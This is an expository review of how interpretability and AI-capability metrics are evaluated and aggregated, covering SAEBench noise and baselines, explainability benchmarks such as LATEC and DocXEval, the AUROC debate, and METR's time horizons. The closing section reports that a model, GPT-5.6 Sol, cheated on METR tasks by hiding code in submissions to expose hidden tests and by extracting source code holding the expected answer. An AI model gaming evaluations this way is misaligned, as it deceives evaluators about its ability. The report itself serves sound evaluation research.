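| SCR by number of latents removed | 2 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.132 | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
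| SAE with 65,000 latents | 0.048 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |

The smaller SAE scores clearly higher when 10 latents are removed and appears to score lower when 500 are removed, though noise makes the second difference less certain. Ten latents are also a larger share of the smaller SAE. Karvonen and colleagues found that this difference in share did not fully explain the low scores of large SAEs.

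### Repeating the test with new random seeds

Chanin tested the metrics against five requirements. A metric should agree with the SAE's true quality where this is known, rise as the SAE trains, and give the same SAE the same score whatever the random seed. Differences in score between SAEs should be larger than the metric's own noise, and the metric should rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

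The audit covered SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, and two versions of sparse probing. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a newer one, called sae-probes, uses 113. To measure noise, Chanin ran each metric five times on the SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the seed:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | As share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
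| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
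| TPP, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each run once, must be for a tester to be 95% confident that the SAEs differ. This gap is about 3.93 times the standard deviation. The multiplier is large because both scores are noisy and because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. For TPP with 50 latents, the required gap is almost as large as the score itself.

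Karvonen and colleagues required every metric to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing the random seed achieves this, since anyone who repeats the test gets the same score, but it also hides how much the score varies between seeds.

### The average in RAVEL

RAVEL's main score looks as reliable as the best probing metric. To compute it, the tester encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies some of Tokyo's latents to Paris, and lets the model continue. The cause score measures how often the edit works, so that the model places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other facts survive, such as that people in Paris speak French. Karvonen and colleagues define the final score as

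disentangle = (cause + isolation)/2.

(An appendix to Chanin's audit assigns these names differently, but its figures fit this definition, since cause averages 0.676, isolation 0.736 and disentangle 0.706.)

Across the five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation, but only 0.001 for their average. If r is the correlation between the two parts, the variance of the average is

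(0.019² + 0.018² + 2r × 0.019 × 0.018)/4.

If the cause and isolation scores varied independently, r would be 0 and their average would have a standard deviation of 0.013. A standard deviation of 0.001 requires an r of about −0.99, which means that whenever a new seed raised the cause score, it lowered the isolation score by almost the same amount. The same calculation for the smaller SAE gives an r of about −0.85.

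The way the tester chooses latents probably explains this. A training procedure selects latents to score well on cause and isolation together. Copying more latents makes the edit succeed more often, but it also disturbs more of the other facts. Runs with different seeds seem to end at different points of this trade-off, with nearly the same total score.

Averaging cause and isolation into the disentangle score also helps, because it cancels variation that comes from the search for latents and leaves a steadier measure of the SAE. In Chanin's tests on very different SAEs, the spread between SAEs was 2.6 times the fluctuations for disentangle, but only 1.0 times for cause and 0.7 times for isolation. For someone who mainly needs edits to succeed, however, cause is the more relevant score, and a gap of 0.05 in cause between two SAEs could easily be noise even if their disentangle scores differ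 reliably.

The average is also misleading because an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, with a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. A score of 0.6 is therefore only 0.1 higher than the score for changing nothing.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin trained four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. The two probing metrics, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentangle score all rose for every SAE. TPP rose or fell depending on how many latents the tester removed. The table shows the change in TPP per billion training tokens, where k is the number of active latents:

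| Latents removed | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | +0.048 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, k = 100 | +0.054 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

SCR fell for all four SAEs when 50 or more latents were removed. With 10 removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

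Chanin considers it clearly wrong for a quality metric to prefer a less trained SAE. This assumes that training improves quality, but training only improves reconstruction and sparsity. Training could also encourage absorption or split concepts among more latents, in which case a falling SCR score would correctly indicate a worse SAE. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why SCR gets worse in larger SAEs.

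That defence works less well for TPP, because the same training can raise or lower the score depending on N, the number of latents removed. If TPP is plotted against N, the curves for earlier and later versions of an SAE must therefore cross, usually between 20 and 50 latents. Perhaps training concentrates each concept in the first few latents removed, so that removing more mostly damages other concepts. TPP could then be measuring something real at every N, but the score at any single N would not measure the quality of the SAE.

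### Differences between similar SAEs

Developers more often compare variants of one design. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The variants differed in how many nested groups of latents each training step used. He split the variation in every score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes during training. Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only 7 of 34 metrics. Pure noise reached that level in fewer than one in a thousand simulations. Four of the seven metrics were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents in use. The others were sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score.

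The RAVEL result is less certain than this suggests. The simulation treated all measurements as independent, even those from the same training run, but training seeds accounted for 26% of the variation in RAVEL scores, about as much as the variants did (25%). For sae-probes, seeds accounted for only 8 to 9%.

On nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at 10 latents, a different variant ranked first for each of the three training seeds. This would not be surprising if the winners were random. The variants may also be about equally good, in which case a good metric should not separate them. Either way, a developer who used such a metric with only one seed might have found a different winner with another.

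The metrics are more useful for comparing SAEs that differ a lot. Across the four SAEs of different designs, the average rank correlation between metrics was +0.44, compared with +0.08 for the Matryoshka variants.

### Checking against known features

Chanin used the artificial features of SynthSAEBench to compare the metrics with a known answer. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and measured their true quality in two ways. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent's direction wⱼ with a different true direction dᵢ to maximize total similarity, then averages |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the pairs. The second, F1, measures whether each latent is active when its matching feature is, and inactive otherwise.

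Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test covers only sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The table shows rank correlations between each metric and the two measures of true quality, for tasks about the 4,096 most common features:

| Metric | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, top 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, top 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, top 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
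| TPP, top 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, top 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, top 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |

SCR with 10 latents is a fairly good guide to feature recovery, but with 500 it tends to give the worse SAE a higher score. Karvonen and colleagues had warned against using 500, but SCR's correlation with feature recovery is already −0.31 at 50, which is within the range where they found consistent rankings. Nobody had selected or trained the 35 SAEs for a high SCR, so the metric is a bad proxy at those settings from the start, not because of a Goodhart effect.

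Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose latents are exactly the true features. Even at SCR's best setting of 10 latents, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible reason is that the perfect SAE represents a bias with a single latent, so removing nine others can only take away information the classifier might need. A worse SAE spreads the bias over many latents, so removing more of them still reduces the bias. This would also explain why the correlation turns negative as N grows.

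Chanin counts a metric as successful if it agrees with either MCC or F1, because the two peak at different sparsity levels. TPP meets this standard at 500 latents, where its correlation with MCC is +0.60, but it falls during training at that setting. At 10 latents, TPP rises during training but has no useful correlation with MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. TPP does not both meet Chanin's standard and rise during training at any of the three settings.

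He advises against using SCR and TPP at all, partly because SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when he altered the artificial features. This evidence is weak because each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation across so few can change a lot by chance. On one version, the correlation for sparse probing was 0.00, which he attributes to an irregular relation between MCC and sparsity. The perfect SAE's low rank and the reversal between 10 and 500 latents are better reasons for caution about SCR and TPP.

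### Random baselines

A metric can correlate with true quality and still give a high score to an SAE that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values during training. In the first version, the decoder's directions never change, so each latent stands for a random direction. In the second, the encoder's weights never change, so random directions determine what each latent responds to. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

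They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. Its encoder trains freely, and its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that turns this far can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

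The stricter versions, which fix either the decoder or the encoder, usually do worse than fully trained SAEs. At an L0 of 160, they explain 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE. BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed decoder score 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, not far above the 0.5 that an edit with no effect would get, while fully trained ones score 0.72 to 0.74. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents score above 0.7 for interpretability.

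Sparse probing is the exception. At an L0 of 225, an SAE with a fixed decoder scores 0.70, the same as a fully trained one, and one with a fixed encoder scores 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, since the tester picks the best of 73,728 for each concept and some will fit by chance. Karvonen and colleagues compared their SAEs with a simpler baseline that uses one of the network's own activity values instead of a latent. A score of 0.72 is about 0.07 above that baseline, but only 0.02 above the random SAE with a fixed decoder.

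Chanin's audit contains two further controls, which help to explain these results. One is a normal SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents, and the other has random weights throughout but the same L0:

| SAE | Probing, 5 latents | sae-probes, 5 latents | Interpretability | TPP, top 10 | SCR, top 10 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.046 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
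| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

Probing metrics and automated interpretability use only the encoder, so they don't measure whether the decoder works. This is why a fixed random decoder lowers sparse probing scores so little. Every score drops clearly when the encoder and decoder are both random, so the metrics do respond to learning. But random SAEs still score high, and a probing score of 0.74 could be mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful SAE.

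The table is also evidence in favour of SCR, TPP and RAVEL, the only metrics here that detect the broken decoder. A developer who followed Chanin's advice to drop SCR and TPP would have to rely on RAVEL and the reconstruction measures to detect such a fault.

### Supervised baselines

A high SAEBench score means that an SAE does well compared with other SAEs, but a supervised method, which learns a concept from labelled examples, often does better. On SynthSAEBench, simple classifiers trained on the full activations detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a supervised method scored 0.87 on RAVEL. Chanin also cites Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that classifiers using SAE latents did worse than ordinary ones when data were scarce, had wrong labels or came from a new source.

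In MIB, Mueller and colleagues similarly found that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons at locating individual variables, and that a supervised method did best.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to SAEs, because their main attraction is that they might reveal concepts nobody has labelled. Metrics that use labelled concepts can't test this. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these metrics cover only a small part of an SAE's latents.

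### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

Of the metrics in Chanin's audit, sae-probes did best. Its scores varied very little across seeds, rose throughout training, and separated different designs better than any other metric except the reconstruction measures. Chanin credits its larger number of datasets and more careful classifier training, and recommends similar changes to the other metrics.

The sae-probes score is an average over 113 datasets, and much of its reliability probably comes from this averaging. Each dataset is a noisy measurement of the same ability, so chance errors partly cancel. But the average doesn't show which concepts an SAE represents badly, so someone interested in a particular kind of concept would need the results for each dataset.

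The evidence that sparse probing measures the right thing is indirect, because the test against known features used 92 artificial probing tasks instead of the real datasets. On tasks about a single feature, accuracy with 16 latents was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing may therefore stop distinguishing between SAEs well before they recover all the features. On the real datasets, sae-probes with 16 latents ranked a different Matryoshka variant first for each of the three training seeds.

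## Averaging several explanation metrics into one ranking

SAEBench does not combine its eight metrics, but researchers who compare feature attribution methods often combine theirs because users want to know which method to choose. They usually group the metrics into faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Faithfulness metrics include the areas under the deletion and insertion curves. Robustness metrics measure how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and complexity metrics measure how much of the input it highlights. The researchers then have to combine scores that have different scales and often favour different methods.

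### Three rules and three winners

Suppose three methods have the made-up scores below. Higher is better for all three metrics, and "simplicity" stands for low complexity.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Mean score | Mean z-score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.67** | −0.22 | 2.33 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.54 | −0.12 | **1.67** |
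| C | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.56 | **0.34** | 2.00 |

A has the best mean score even though it ranks last on two metrics. The faithfulness scores span 0.50, while the scores on each of the other metrics span only 0.10, so A's lead in faithfulness outweighs its losses elsewhere.

A z-score is a method's score minus the average of the three methods, divided by their standard deviation. Z-scores give every metric the same spread, and C now wins because of its clear lead in simplicity. B has the best mean rank, with one first place and two second places, although it took both second places by only 0.01 or 0.02 over the last method.

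The right rule depends on whether a gap of 0.1 in robustness matters as much as a gap of 0.5 in faithfulness, which no calculation can settle. Weighting the ranks makes this judgement explicit. B wins with equal weights. A wins if faithfulness has more than 60% of the weight and the other two metrics share the rest equally, and C wins if simplicity has more than half. Equal weights aren't neutral, because adding more simplicity metrics moves the result towards C. Z-scores and ranks also depend on which methods are compared, so adding a fourth method can change the order of the first three, a problem familiar from voting theory.

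Researchers also have to choose settings within each metric, such as what replaces removed pixels. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) illustrates how they can exploit this freedom when there are no known correct explanations to check against.

### LATEC and disagreement between metrics

Klein, Lüth and colleagues built the benchmark LATEC to measure how much the choice of metrics matters (*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, 2024). LATEC applies 17 attribution methods to networks that classify images, three-dimensional scans or point clouds, with three datasets and three network designs for each type of data. It scores the methods with 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity. The benchmark has 50 scores for each of 7,560 combinations, or 378,000 in total.

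Klein and colleagues object to the common practice of normalising and averaging the scores of a few metrics. Some metrics have no upper limit, some are correlations and others are distances, and a single extreme value can decide the average. Their benchmark, LATEC, instead ranks the methods separately on each metric, using median scores for each dataset and network. It then reports the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within a criterion. The standard deviation can distinguish methods that have the same mean rank. A method that comes eighth on every metric and one that comes first on half and fifteenth on the rest both have a mean rank of 8, but their standard deviations are 0 and 7.

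To measure how far the metrics agree, the researchers tested whether a method's ranks within a criterion varied less than random ranks would. KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP passed in a large majority of cases on images, while four other methods, including occlusion, passed in only about 27%. Random ranks would pass about 10% of the time at the chosen significance level, so for these four methods the result often depends on which metric a study uses. A failed test doesn't prove that the metrics disagree, because a test on three or six ranks can easily miss moderate agreement.

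Expected Gradients ranked best overall in LATEC, although none of the related studies that Klein and colleagues compared had included it. Neither VarGrad nor SmoothGrad substantially improved faithfulness, which conflicts with ROAR, where VarGrad did far better than the base methods.

Metrics can agree and still be wrong. Klein and colleagues distrust the three complexity metrics, even though these agreed almost completely. The metrics ranked Grad-CAM and attention maps as especially complex, although these maps look more compact and less noisy than the others. This is probably because the metrics treat each pixel separately, so a few scattered pixels count as simpler than one solid patch. A low standard deviation would make this doubtful result look reliable.

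Under Klein and colleagues' scheme, readers have to compare three numbers per method and criterion instead of one. They checked that the top five methods keep their ranks when the methods' own settings change. But the correct explanations for the networks in LATEC aren't known, so the results can't show that averaging ranks over many metrics identifies more faithful methods than averaging scores.

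Researchers can detect some bad metrics without knowing which explanations are correct. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared 14 metrics on nine real explanation methods and three dummy methods, such as random heat maps. If a metric ranks a random map above real explanations, that is a reason to doubt it. They also found that some metrics were so highly correlated that they may be redundant. Averaging redundant metrics counts the same evidence more than once.

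### Correlated metrics in DocXEval

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. Five of the nine faithfulness metrics, including AOPC and sufficiency, correlated strongly with each other. A sixth, Sensitivity-N, correlated moderately with other faithfulness metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Monotonicity correlation was only weakly related to one of them, and the last two, monotonicity and infidelity, were unrelated to all the others.

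Those two metrics failed to separate most of the methods. A method scores 1 on monotonicity if the model's output changes steadily as features are added or removed, and 0 otherwise. Slight noise is enough to break the pattern, so most scores were 0. Infidelity scores were almost the same for every method except the two based on attention. Near-identical scores are a problem for ranking, because even a meaningless difference can put methods one or more places apart. Saifullah and colleagues therefore tested whether the differences between methods were statistically significant, and their charts join methods that did not differ significantly. On these two metrics, all or nearly all methods ended up in one group. Many differences on other metrics were not significant either.

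The strong correlations among the other five metrics are weaker evidence than they seem. Every removal-based metric in DocXEval replaces the same groups of features with the same values, so the metrics share any error from unnatural inputs. The attribution methods that need replacement values also use these values. Occlusion replaces parts of the input and records the change in output, which is close to what these metrics measure. This similarity may partly explain why it ranked first for faithfulness.

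Methods with good mean ranks can also disagree about what a model relies on. Occlusion, raw attention and Integrated Gradients were the most consistent across the criteria. On a collection of scanned documents, raw attention suggested that one model relied mostly on the page image, which supplied up to 80% of the top-ranked features, while Integrated Gradients suggested that the same model relied mostly on the text.

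### Soft and thresholded metrics

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) used mean z-scores to study metrics that compare a heat map with a region marked in advance, such as a tumour. These metrics measure agreement with the marking, not faithfulness. The study represented each region in four ways (as a filled area, an outline, a box and a point) and tested four attribution methods with four metrics. Each metric had a soft version, which uses the values in the heat map, and a thresholded version, which keeps the top 10% of the map and treats all of it as equally important.

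The rankings compared the four representations of the region separately for each attribution method. On MosMed, a set of chest CT scans, switching from soft to thresholded metrics changed the top-ranked representation for three of the four methods (75%). For Grad-CAM, for example, the box came first with soft metrics and the point with thresholded ones.

The published scores can also answer that second question. For each representation, the mean z-scores of the four methods add up to zero, so they measure how well each method did compared with the other three. The highest score therefore identifies the leading method for that representation:

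| Dataset | Methods whose leading representation changed | Representations whose leading method changed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial images | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| BRISC2025 (brain scans) | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Artificial 3D shapes | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| MosMed (chest scans) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

On MosMed, the plain gradient ranked first for all four representations with soft metrics, and for all but the point with thresholded ones. The brain scans had a change rate of only 25% in the published ranking, but their best method changed every time, from Guided Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM. Someone choosing an attribution method should therefore worry more about the brain scans than about MosMed. With only four methods and four representations, the exact counts matter less than how differently the two rankings can behave.

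Karagoz and colleagues recommend using both versions and reporting how scores change with the threshold. Across the ten thresholds they tried, a metric based on the highest point of the map barely changed, while one based on distances changed most. Reporting this takes little extra computation once the heat maps exist, but readers must then interpret a curve instead of a single number for each thresholded score.

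### Weighted merging of explanations

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) look for a compromise between conflicting metrics. Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, and an explanation is rarely best on every criterion. They therefore use multi-criteria decision-making, a family of procedures for weighing options with conflicting advantages.

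One of these procedures, TOPSIS, compares each method with an imaginary ideal that has the best score on every metric, and with an imaginary worst case. It divides each metric's scores by the square root of the sum of their squares and multiplies them by the metric's weight. If S⁺ is the method's distance from the ideal and S⁻ its distance from the worst case, then

closeness = S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻).

In the example, equal weights give method A a closeness of 0.77, B 0.16 and C 0.22. The division does not equalize the metrics' spreads, so faithfulness dominates as it did in the mean score.

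For each prediction, Chatterjee and colleagues score the explanations from LIME, Anchors and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) for complexity, faithfulness and stability. They then use the closeness values as weights to merge the three explanations into a single ranking of features, rather than to pick one method. In the weighted-sum version, a feature that a method ranks second receives a quarter of that method's weight, and one it ranks third receives a ninth.

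Their complexity metric can differ between explanations of the same input only if some features tie in rank. It is calculated from the sum of 1/rank over all features, the number of features, and the standard deviation of the ranks, and without ties the ranks are always 1, 2, 3 and so on in some order. This weakness affects the weights, which without ties are a compromise between only the other two criteria.

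The researchers tested eight decision procedures and three ways of merging on five datasets, and recommended TOPSIS with the weighted sum. They mainly wanted the merged explanation not to be the worst on any metric. But they judged it by the same three metrics that had set the weights, so a good result shows that the method balanced those metrics, not that the merged explanation is closer to what the model computed. Merging also hides the disagreement between the three original explanations, which might have warned readers not to trust any of them.

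Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue for examining such disagreement instead of averaging it away. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heat maps overlapped before and after fine-tuning. This ranks networks, not attribution methods:

| Overlap of heat maps | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Average |
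|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.451 |

The top two networks swap places depending on the attribution method. InceptionV3 has the better average, but only DenseNet201 has nearly the same stability with both methods. Elangovan and Ting warn that a developer could report only the LayerCAM result for InceptionV3 and make its explanations look more dependable than they are. They recommend testing several attribution methods or limiting the claim to the one tested. Testing several adds a column to the results for each method. Their experiment supports the need for these columns, although it covers only two closely related methods and one task.

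### Separate scores and human ratings

Schuff and colleagues oppose single-score leaderboards for explanations. They argue that a score that is valid when a leaderboard opens can become invalid as developers build systems to raise it, because the new systems differ from those on which the score was checked. They think averaging several scores would not solve this problem, since the qualities they are meant to measure may be useful independently and have different scales. They want researchers to measure each quality separately, using automatic scores checked against human judgement, together with people's ratings and comments.

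A study of the HotpotQA leaderboard supports reporting scores separately. Joint-precision and joint-recall fell into the same group as people's ratings of the explanations, while joint-F1, the score used for ranking, did not. The ranking therefore relied on a less relevant score than others already on the leaderboard, though those two were only moderately related to the ratings.

If the scores are reported separately, readers have to choose a method themselves. They can rule out a method if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, as when two removal curves don't cross. But they can't rule out any of the three methods in the example at the start this way, so they would have to decide which quality matters most.

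Human ratings take more work to collect. In the HotpotQA study, each of the 75 raters judged the answers to 25 questions. Ratings can also mislead. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred one decision aid but made better decisions with another. Users also can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful to the model.

Schuff and colleagues suggest that using several scores might have slowed the decline of joint-F1, but they did not test this. The ERASER results give reason to doubt it, since one wrapper raised two separately reported scores at once.

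### Evaluation cards

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a standard form for papers that introduce a new explanation metric. They reviewed eleven surveys and found that papers often don't state which quality a metric measures, when its results are valid, or how it relates to other metrics. The form has twelve fields, including the metric's assumptions, known failures and "gaming risk" (how a method could score well without giving better explanations). Another field records which quality should take priority in the intended use if the metric conflicts with others, and why.

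Their example is a card for the deletion area. Its gaming-risk entry describes a method that picks pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason. If deletion and insertion conflict, the card recommends deletion for safety audits meant to identify which features the model needs. This advice is more useful than an average of the two scores because it depends on what the evaluation is for.

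The same card also describes a high deletion area as a good result, although a lower area is better under the usual definition. The form's twelve fields include none for the formula or for which direction is better, so someone who combined metrics using only the cards could count this one the wrong way round.

Gipiškis and Kurasova expect the cards to take authors little time, and suggest that a language model could fill in the factual fields while authors handle those that need judgement. Readers would have more to read with each added metric, and a benchmark like LATEC would need 20 cards. The proposal includes one completed card but no trial with authors, reviewers or readers. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting at workshops, where feedback is quick. Authors have little incentive to publicise ways to game their own metrics, so a trial there could check whether they identify real ones.

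## Time horizons, indices and leaderboards for AI models

People who compare whole AI models also have to choose between a curve or table and a single number. AI companies cite these single numbers when they release a model, and many more people read them than read explanation scores. The oldest dispute over this choice is about the area under the ROC curve, a score for ordinary classifiers.

### Error costs and the area under the ROC curve

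Suppose a classifier gives each patient a score for the risk of a disease, and doctors refer everyone above a threshold. With a lower threshold, they refer more sick patients but also more healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of sick patients referred against the share of healthy patients referred, for every threshold. The area under this curve is the AUROC, which MIB uses for known circuits.

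In 2009 the statistician David Hand objected that the area under the ROC curve weighs the two kinds of error differently for different classifiers. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) call it "fundamentally incoherent" for this reason in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*. Each threshold suits a particular view of how bad one error is compared with the other. If patients at the threshold have a 10% chance of being sick, referring them is no better or worse than not referring them for someone who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a needless referral. At 50%, the same is true for someone who considers the two errors equally bad.

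If all users choose the best threshold for their own costs, one minus the area is proportional to their average loss. But the weight given to each view of the costs depends on how many patients the classifier places near the matching threshold. If one classifier puts most patients near 10% and another puts most near 50%, their areas describe different groups of users. Removal curves at least use the same weights for every method. Hand's alternative, the H measure, does the same for classifiers by using one distribution of costs for all of them.

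Flach and colleagues defended the area. According to *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015), the area's defenders reject Hand's distribution of costs as unnatural and show that the area is consistent under slightly different assumptions. For example, suppose users pick the share of patients to refer at random, between 0 and 100%, instead of choosing the best threshold. If half of the patients are sick, the expected error rate is 0.75 − A/2, where A is the area. This formula is the same for every classifier, so a larger area always means a lower expected error rate. The disagreement is therefore about whether users know their costs and set the threshold accordingly, in which case Hand's objection applies.

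### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports one point on a curve instead of an area. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled people to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The fit is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so the predicted chance of success at a task of length t is

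p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. The headline figure gives h and leaves out k.

A second published point is enough to recover k. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so if t₈₀ is the 80% horizon, then

k = ln 4/ln(h/t₈₀).

On the original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. This gives k = ln 4/ln(289/27) = 0.58. Every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.58), or about two thirds. A month earlier, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its 80% horizon was 32 minutes, so k = 0.85 and each doubling multiplies the odds by 0.55. The table shows what the two curves predict:

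| Human time for the task | 5 min | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 85% | 71% | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 95% | 88% | 70% | 42% | 18% |

The curves cross at about 46 minutes, where both models succeed about 75% of the time. Opus 4.5's headline 50% horizon is 1.8 times as long as Codex-Max's, but Codex-Max looks more reliable on short tasks. Someone delegating many 15-minute jobs would choose the wrong model by following the headline figure. Neither lead is certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizons are wide and overlap. They run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for Codex-Max.

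Many users need more than 50% or even 80% reliability. Extending the fitted curves to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for Codex-Max, but both are far outside the range where the fit is dependable. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which have been very similar. This is a reasonable argument for using the 50% horizon to measure progress over several years, but it is less helpful for choosing between two models. From Codex-Max to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose by 78% while the 80% horizon fell by 16%.

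The logistic curve also hides differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% chance is therefore often the wrong prediction for a user who knows which kind of task is coming. Success also doesn't always fall as tasks get longer. Some readers of METR's results for Opus 4.5 noticed that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours but about half of those of four to sixteen hours. Few tasks were in this range, and many of them were about cybersecurity, so the pattern may reflect the subject more than the length.

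In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. METR (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly lay within the old confidence intervals. But METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because too few of its tasks are that long.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model exposed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another task, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

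| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule for scoring cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. Counting them as successes rewards the model for something other than doing the task. Excluding them removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the ones that determine a long horizon, and this is why the interval is so wide.

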